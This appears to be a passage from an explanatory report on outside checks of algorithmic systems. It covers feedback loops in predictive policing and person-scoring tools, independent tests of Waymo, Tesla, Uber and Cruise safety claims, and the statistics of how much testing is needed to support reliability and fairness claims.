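When only the patrol's finds are added to the records, A appears to have more than three times as much crime as B, although both have the same amount. Adding residents' reports keeps the records close to the truth, but the patrol still goes to A every day. Its extra record each day increases A's lead from 10 crimes to 110, and B is unlikely to catch up. Without the patrol's finds, chance differences in reporting would probably have put B ahead at some point and sent the patrol there.

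In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed a more general version of this problem, in which the software sends patrols to each district in proportion to its recorded crime. They modelled the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The colour of a ball drawn at random decides where the patrol goes, and any crime the patrol finds adds another ball of that colour. They proved that if one of two districts has even slightly more crime, nearly all patrols eventually go there. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the effect but does not always remove it. As a remedy, they proposed giving less weight to crimes that patrols find in districts they are often sent to.

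The best-known evidence from real records is a 2016 study by the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran Oakland's drug crime records through the algorithm that PredPol's founders had published. Lum introduced the study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), an American non-profit. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, the forecasts would have led police to target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although health surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

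PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws more heavily in some neighbourhoods than in others. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, Brian MacDonald of PredPol said the company's practice was "to use the most objective data available". This is a good objection to treating the Oakland result as a measurement of PredPol's product, because police learn of most burglaries and car thefts from the victims, whether or not a patrol is nearby. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers a related objection, that PredPol learns from crime reports and not arrests, by explaining that the Oakland data were crime reports too. But drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so even reports of them depend heavily on where officers look.

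The company's defence is limited in two ways. First, some groups of victims are more likely to report crime than others. According to The Markup, a US government survey found that only 41% of violent crimes were reported to the police in 2019, and that white victims were less likely to report them than Black or Hispanic victims. Forecasts can reflect that difference even if patrols add nothing to the records. Second, some products use data other than crimes reported by victims. Shreveport's model used juvenile arrests and calls about disorder as well as past property crime, and arrests depend directly on what officers do.

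A feedback loop also depends on officers acting on the forecasts. The Markup compared PredPol's predictions with arrests in 11 police departments and found that arrest rates in an area were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. Visits of less than a minute, as in Los Angeles, are unlikely to add many crimes to the records. The loop may therefore have been weak in practice, partly because officers used the software so little. Patrols that deter crime would have the opposite effect, lowering recorded crime where officers go. Mohler and colleagues noted that their model did not account for the effect of patrols, and suggested including patrol times and places in later versions.

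PredPol's founders used data from their Los Angeles trial to test for bias. According to the inspector general's review, the share of arrests involving people from minorities did not differ significantly between days when officers used the software's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have sent officers disproportionately to the same neighbourhoods. The Markup's 2021 investigation found that the software's predictions fell disproportionately on areas with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. Some of that pattern could reflect where people report more crime, so it does not by itself show that the forecasts were wrong.

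### Lists of people

The designers of violence-risk tools tend to report better accuracy than independent evaluators do. Police tools that score individuals are also difficult to evaluate because officers' response to a high score can affect what happens to the person next. The European Union now bans some uses of these tools.

RAND studied Chicago's Strategic Subject List in the same project as the Shreveport trial. In 2013 the police used an algorithm to pick the 426 people with the highest estimated risk of involvement in gun violence, and gave their names to local commanders, who were supposed to take preventive action. RAND's 2016 evaluation compared them with similar people not on the list. People on the list were about as likely as the others to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

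Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. If so, being on the list helped to cause the arrests, and counting them as correct predictions would exaggerate the algorithm's accuracy. Chicago's police objected that the study covered an early version, which they had since replaced. That was a fair point about the algorithm, but improving it would not have given commanders the guidance they lacked.

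In Los Angeles, the scoring system for Operation LASER, which the police designed with a research firm, could create a feedback loop. Analysts gave people five points each for factors such as gang membership, being on parole or a previous arrest with a handgun, and one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years, meaning a recorded encounter with some connection to a gun. Officers received bulletins about the people with the highest scores, so an encounter could raise someone's score and make further encounters more likely.

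The inspector general found in 2019 that police areas chose people for the list inconsistently and kept records too poor to measure the effect. Officers had few if any actual contacts with most people on the list and often reported that they could not find them. The department proposed removing gang membership and police contacts from the criteria.

LASER also directed patrols to high-crime zones. The programme's designers had found effects on some types of crime in their studies. When the inspector general compared 13 police areas, violent crime had changed more favourably inside the zones than outside them in seven, and no better or worse in the other six. Up to a third of the recorded patrol time came from vehicles parked at police buildings inside the zones. The inspector general's comparison was simple and does not show that the earlier studies were wrong, but those studies had not used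 the newer patrol data.

In England, West Midlands Police led development of a model to predict who would commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife. Early tests on stored records suggested its predictions were up to 75% accurate. The developers then found a mistake in the code that defined the training data. Correcting it reduced accuracy to below 20%. They reported this in 2020 to the force's ethics committee, an outside panel that publishes its papers, and the police never used the model in operations.

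## How well have automated vehicle makers' safety claims held up to outside checks?

Outside checks have supported some automated vehicle makers' safety claims and undermined others. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has published the most detailed evidence. Researchers funded by insurers used a different method and also found that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Tesla's claims have held up less well. Outsiders who saw the data behind a regulator's statement that Tesla's driver assistance cut crashes by about 40% found that it did not support the statement. Tesla has also released too little information about its driverless taxis for anyone to judge their safety properly. Crash rates also miss some dangerous faults. For example, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

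### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

In Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo's research team compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. The company's later updates use the same method:

1. Count Waymo's crashes. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles.
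2. Calculate a human crash rate from police records and mileage in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.
3. Correct for injury crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of them, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68.
4. Multiply the human rate by Waymo's mileage, to find how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

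The 2025 study found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but the 95% interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles. The table gives Waymo's published results for that distance, with crash counts and intervals calculated from its percentages.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
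|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

These intervals reflect uncertainty from chance but not from a badly chosen human benchmark. Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object touched its car, whoever was at fault. The biggest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. The difference was smaller for rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

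The correction for unreported crashes, which sceptics are likely to question, makes only a modest difference. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Another choice has a larger effect: Waymo calculates the human crash rate per mile by counting the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so this nearly doubles the human rate. It is still the right choice. If two drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, each has crashed once in 100 miles, but dividing one crash by their combined 200 miles would make them look twice as safe.

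Outsiders can recompute most of Waymo's safety results because the company publishes its mileage by area and the federal report number of each crash it counts. Anyone can look up the crashes and apply different rules for which ones to include, such as adding back those in which nothing touched the Waymo car but it may have contributed. They cannot measure the mileage themselves.

Waymo also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study of liability claims, which people make against a driver's insurer for injury or property damage. These claims don't depend on anyone calling the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the reductions as 88% and 92%. With so few claims, the 95%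 intervals are wide, at roughly 78% to 95% for property damage and 72% to 99% for injury. Swiss Re supplied the human data, but four of the six authors had also worked on Waymo's 2024 crash study, so this was not an independent test.

### The insurers' institute tries another way

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), its own comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo had added an estimate of the crashes human drivers fail to report. *Rise of the machines* instead removed the Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported.

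Three researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from all driverless car companies between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cars under manual control and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. They read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the rest. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

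Those 64 crashes in 50 million miles come to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. The sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, many of them scrapes at very low speed. Counting all of them would put Waymo's rate 83% above the human one, and counting only the 25 rated a definite "yes" would put it 88% below. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if Teoh and colleagues had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 crashes they judged too minor. They found mentions of the police in 16% of the reports they had excluded across all companies. If the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would still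 be about 44% below the human one.

The institute found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods produce very different crash rates. The institute estimated 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.28 for Waymo, while Waymo's own figures are 3.77 and 0.67.

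The benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute found 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the dense parts of the city where its cars drive, while the institute's includes Oakland and the suburbs. The years covered also differ. Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco would still be about 47% below the institute's benchmark, even though the comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage by counting injuries that a human driver might never have reported.

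The two studies are not fully independent. The institute relied on Waymo's mileage, and two of its researchers had earlier written a checklist for such studies with members of Waymo's team. Neither seems likely to explain the result. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to hide a crash rate as high as human drivers'.

### What critics say the comparison leaves out

One objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing actual driving. That comparison is useful to a city, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car needs a different one. The Swiss Re study partly provides it by comparing Waymo with the newest human-driven cars. The reductions were still 86% for property damage claims and 90% for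 injury claims, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap. Nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

Driverless cars also travel empty between passengers, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving better. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Empty trips cannot explain the 68% reduction in all crashes, which include those that damaged only property.

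Some results rest on very few crashes. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but it had just two crashes there. The institute found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, stressed that usable data is much harder to get for automated vehicles than for human drivers. The institute made a similar complaint, and its president said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

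The biggest gap in the evidence is on companies other than Waymo. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, and Waymo is the only driverless operator that publishes enough data for this kind of crash-rate comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which is possible for every company that files crash reports. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes point in the same direction as Waymo's. But this method can't show whether one company crashes more often than another, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

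### Tesla's claims for driver assistance

Tesla's best-known safety claims concern driver assistance, not driverless cars. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation of a fatal crash in Florida in which a driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot. Using data supplied by Tesla, the agency stated that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Crashes in which airbags deployed fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles.

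Quality Control Systems, a small American research firm, sued to obtain the data and published a reanalysis in 2019. NHTSA had studied 43,781 cars, but for most of them the data did not fully account for the miles driven before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. If a car crashed once in 10,000 miles before installation but the data included only 5,000 of those miles, its crash rate would look twice as high as it was, and an unchanged rate afterward would look like an improvement. Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation.

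Tesla correctly objected that the firm had ignored most of the cars, but the firm had left them out because their mileage was incomplete. The remaining cars were an unrepresentative minority, so the 59% rise does not show that Autosteer caused crashes either. NHTSA had already said in 2018 that it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked, and its comparison did not consider whether drivers had the feature switched on. For two years, people had treated Tesla's figures as an independent finding because NHTSA had repeated them.

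Tesla's newer claims concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name needs a supervising driver. Its executives have called cars using FSD "10x safer" than human-driven ones, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, has shown a chart claiming "85% less crashes". In a letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators drew on a Reuters investigation to list problems with the method:

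- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with all cars on American roads, which are much older on average.
- It counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
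- Its data come from the cars' own transmissions, which a severe crash can cut off.

All four would tend to make FSD look safer than it is. The senators did not estimate the effect of correcting them, so FSD could still be safer than unaided driving, but by a smaller margin. NHTSA does not require companies to have such statistics verified before advertising them.

### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, using about a dozen cars with a human safety monitor in each. It reported 14 crashes in roughly eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles and crashed once every 57,000 miles, compared with once every 500,000 miles for the average American driver.

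That comparison is unfair to Tesla. One crash per 500,000 miles is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes, which counts each crash once, however many vehicles are involved. According to Waymo's figures for 2022, the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. Tesla also had to report contacts that human drivers would not report to the police.

Nobody could tell how serious Tesla's crashes were, because for nearly a year it withheld the descriptions as confidential business information. Other companies published theirs. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the descriptions that Tesla eventually released, covering July 2025 to March 2026. They fall into four groups:

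| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The Tesla hit an object or a parked vehicle while driving itself | 6 |
| A remote operator took over and drove into something | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 |

Most of the 17 crashes were minor. One person went to hospital, a safety monitor whose car had been hit from behind by an SUV. The cars hit objects including a chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch and an electricity pole, and remote operators drove into a fence and a construction barrier. Only a few of the crashes would probably count under the institute's test, and human drivers would have had about three such crashes over 800,000 miles. The data therefore cannot show whether Tesla's cars did better or worse than people, or how they would have done without monitors who could step in.

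Tesla later began to remove the monitors. In July 2026 it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" has no standard meaning. At the human crash rates the institute found, an average driver would have about a one in five chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash, and a better than even chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

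Tesla made a stronger claim in October, in its first safety report on its driverless taxis. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese news site, says the report counts no injuries over 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles), compared with nine injury crashes expected for human drivers. If that count is complete, luck is very unlikely to explain it. But Tesla's own crash reports from July 2025 include two injuries, so the safety report must either leave out supervised driving or define an injury more narrowly. To check the claim, an outsider would need separate mileage figures for supervised and unsupervised driving.

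The newest figures also lack the detail needed to interpret them. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the first two months of service for Tesla's new two-seat taxi. Without mileage or crash descriptions, readers cannot tell whether that is many. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether that total included supervised miles.

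### The Uber death and the Cruise crash

Crash investigators can demand recordings and documents, so they can learn things that crash rates don't show. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings.

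Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and programmed its own system to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and criticised how Uber managed safety.

An independent test could very plausibly have caught the software fault, since the scenario is not unusual and testing it would have required only a track, a dummy and a bicycle. Volvo later simulated the crash, and its standard braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Catching the driver's inattention would have required an operational test in which testers watched drivers through long, dull shifts.

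In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car then pulled over towards the kerb, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about an October 2023 crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise staff played a video of the crash to officials, but a review by the company's lawyers found that a poor internet connection had disrupted the playback and that staff had not pointed out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024.

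A tester might have found the fault by placing a dummy partly under a car that had just crashed and checking whether the car stayed still. Few people would have thought of that test beforehand, although the general question of when a car should not move after a crash is obvious. No test of the car would have prevented the incomplete disclosure; regulators needed a right to the full recording.

Public data gave reason to doubt Cruise's safety claims. In 2023 the company published figures suggesting that its cars had far fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover used mileage and crash reports that companies had filed with regulators to estimate that Cruise had roughly 59 to 64 crashes per million miles in San Francisco. That was well above the rate for human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's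 rate was below it. The counts included minor contacts, and Cruise's came from less than a million miles. They still show that an outsider with mileage data could detect a difference between two driverless companies' crash rates, and that one company's good record is no evidence about another's.

### Waymo and the school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

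Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and wrote in its opening notice that other cases were highly likely. Waymo updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 of them in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin had documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to stop driving at school travel times. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped.

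The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five human drivers passed the same bus.

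In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Both statements could be true, because the later incidents may have happened mainly in the winter and a car can break the law without getting a ticket. The inquiry has not yet reached a finding.

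Track tests with a school bus could plausibly have caught the original fault, but only if they used the August release. Waymo says earlier versions did not behave this way, so a car that passed an approval test in the spring could have failed the same test in the autumn. Testers would also have needed to vary the position of the bus and the length of the stop, since the fault appeared only in certain circumstances. To find the January error, they would have had to test the remote assistants as well as the car.

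None of these cases affects Waymo's crash comparison, because no one was hit. A company's vehicles can crash far less often than human drivers and still have a fault that puts children at risk.

Waymo recalled its software twice more in 2026. It issued one recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It issued the other in June because cars had entered closed freeway construction zones, sometimes without recognising them, according to a report filed with NHTSA (2026). Waymo had already restricted freeway driving by then. Testers could stage both situations on a track, and closed lanes are common enough that any road test programme should include them. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only ordinary streets, so it would not have revealed a problem on freeways.

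Outsiders have shown they can find faults before rollout when they have a system to test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a driving system whose code is public, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only six of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers also found dangerous situations they had not known about. Commercial systems are far better than Autoware.Universe, so their faults would take longer to find.

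### Outside tests of driver assistance

Anyone can buy a car with driver assistance, so outsiders can test it without the maker's permission. In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in these systems. Its staff checked whether each car detected a driver who looked away or let go of the wheel, how quickly it gave a warning and what it did if the driver ignored the warning. IIHS rated one of the 14 systems "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor", including both of Tesla's.

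These ratings do not measure how well a car steers or brakes. A system that drives smoothly may need better safeguards, because its driver has less reason to pay attention. BMW objected to the institute's emphasis on cameras that watch the driver, saying its own testing had found no clear advantage in them for systems that already require hands on the wheel. Outsiders would need to see those tests to judge the result. The institute also has a financial interest, since insurers save money when there are fewer crashes, but that interest favours no particular carmaker.

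In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi worked with the state broadcaster to test 36 cars with driver assistance in dangerous situations, including on a motorway closed for the test. The hazards included an animal running into the road and a car ahead swerving away to reveal a stopped vehicle. Two Tesla models did best on the motorway, avoiding a collision in five of six scenarios, while several prominent Chinese models managed three or fewer.

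Musk publicised the result. A group of brands that use Huawei's technology refused to comment on what it called a "so-called test", and critics questioned whether every car had met the hazards at the same speed and distance. Any such differences would make the ranking less reliable. The ranking also rests on only six scenarios, so two equally good cars could easily score five and three by chance. These problems matter less for the finding that even the best cars failed at least once, which is enough to show that a driver must keep watching. The results cannot be used to estimate a crash rate, because Dongchedi chose the situations for their difficulty, and they do not apply to driverless taxis, which use different systems.

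Some testers have an interest in seeing a product fail. Dan O'Dowd, whose company Green Hills Software sells software to the car industry, has paid for a campaign against Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. In 2022 his group released videos of a Tesla hitting child-sized dummies. Tesla demanded that he take them down and said the tests misrepresented its technology. Some Tesla owners then filmed their own cars stopping for dummies or real children. O'Dowd is a third party, but his business interest means his tests are not independent. Viewers also cannot know how many attempts either side left out.

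A staged test can still reveal a real failure. In June 2025, a few months before Waymo's cars began passing school buses in Austin, O'Dowd's group and other campaigners filmed a Tesla using FSD there as it drove past a stopped school bus and hit a child-sized dummy. The conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test with the same software version and publish every run, but it is also why anyone ran the test in the first place.

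## How much testing is enough, and what does waiting cost?

One failure can prove that a system has a fault, but showing that failures are rare takes many trials. A police force can check whether its facial recognition system stays within the usual limit on false alerts with a few thousand independent passes in front of its cameras. No company can drive its automated cars far enough before rollout to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Some of the evidence about their safety therefore has to come from public use, and people disagree about how early public use should begin.

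### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest *p* that remains possible satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

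*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

*Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, recommends a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most uses of live facial recognition. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, a tester needs about 3,000 passes by people who are not on the watchlist without a false alert. If one false alert occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 passes, and if two occur, about 6,300.

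A good system can fail a test that allows no errors. The National Physical Laboratory expected Corsight's software to give one false alert in 5,700 passes with 18,000 faces on the watchlist. At that rate, 3,000 passes would produce at least one false alert about 41% of the time, even though the software is well within the limit. If that happens, the tester should continue the test rather than reject the product.

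The passes must also be independent. At threshold 55, three volunteers triggered all seven false alerts in NPL's test, and the published rates imply that one woman triggered five of them in about ten walks. If someone's face closely resembles a watchlist photograph, the cameras will probably flag them repeatedly. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) warn in *Biometric Testing Best Practices* that ten samples from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one from each of 1,000. Three hundred people walking past ten times each would therefore not satisfy the rule of three.

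Measuring an error rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Under Mansfield and Wayman's "rule of 30", a tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. A system that makes one error in 1,000 passes would need about 30,000 independent passes.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how far automated vehicles would have to drive to support three claims about each rate with 95% confidence.

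| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Small improvements are the hardest to show, and showing a 5% cut in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, close to the 275 million, but only after years of carrying passengers. Testing claims about injuries and crashes takes far fewer miles, which is why the best evidence about Waymo concerns those.

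Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car before it reaches the road. Their alternative starts with an assessor's confidence, θ, that the car meets its design goal. This confidence could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, or checks on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car. They then make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with θ. For a test without deaths, the distance needed to become 95% sure that the death rate is below *p* is

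*n* ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

where ε is the death rate that the designers aimed for and 19 is the odds corresponding to 95%. Suppose they aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers:

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 70% | 194 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost the same distance as in the RAND study, and a more sceptical one needs more. The method is more realistic than starting from nothing, but its result depends heavily on the starting figure. A maker who persuades the assessor to start at 90% instead of 50% avoids about 200 million miles of testing, so outsiders need to examine the grounds for that figure as carefully as the driving record. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers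 still considered the simpler calculation useful for exposing claims based on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

The records must also distinguish between types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of a safety monitor that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to be cautious.

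### Why comparing groups takes more people

Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one NPL measured for Corsight's software, which found 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, with a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists. If everyone walks past once, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.86 × 0.14) / (0.94 − 0.86)² ≈ 217

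The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

With one walk each from its 51 Black men and 86 White men, NPL would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the gap. Its volunteers walked about ten times each, which helped, but less than ten times as many people would have. A man with an unflattering watchlist photograph or a large sunhat is likely to be missed on walk after walk. If ρ is the correlation between one person's walks, then *m* walks by that person are worth

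*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. NPL's standard errors imply that ρ was about 0.25 for White men, so their ten walks were worth about three. However many times a man walked past, he could never contribute more than four walks' worth of evidence.

NPL found no significant difference partly because the groups were small and partly because of the test it used. The gap was 7.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5. A direct comparison of the two groups would have given a p-value of about 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 500 tests. NPL instead tested for any differences among six groups defined by ethnicity and gender, and got a p-value of 0.15. Choosing the highest and lowest of six groups after seeing the results usually exaggerates a difference, but the Cambridge study had separately found that the software recognised Black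 men best. NPL also noted that more Black volunteers attended on 28 July, when the software had its highest detection rate, so conditions that day may explain part of the gap.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that two groups are equal. NPL's figures are compatible with a true gap of about three to 13 points. To claim equality, a tester should decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, then show that the whole range of plausible gaps is smaller than that. If the limit were five points and the software really found 90% of both groups, this would take about 620 people per group with one walk each, compared with 401 people in NPL's entire test.

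### What still counts after an update

These calculations assume that the product stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that road testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that every new version needs some road testing. The RAND study's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles a month. If its maker updated the software monthly, each version could drive enough miles without a crash to support a claim about crashes, but not one about injuries or deaths.

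Tests of brakes and sensors still count if those parts have not changed. Evidence about a separate safety subsystem might also still count, if the subsystem is simple enough to check thoroughly and prevents most serious crashes. But Zhao and colleagues point out that new driving software changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. A software update introduced Waymo's school bus fault, for example.

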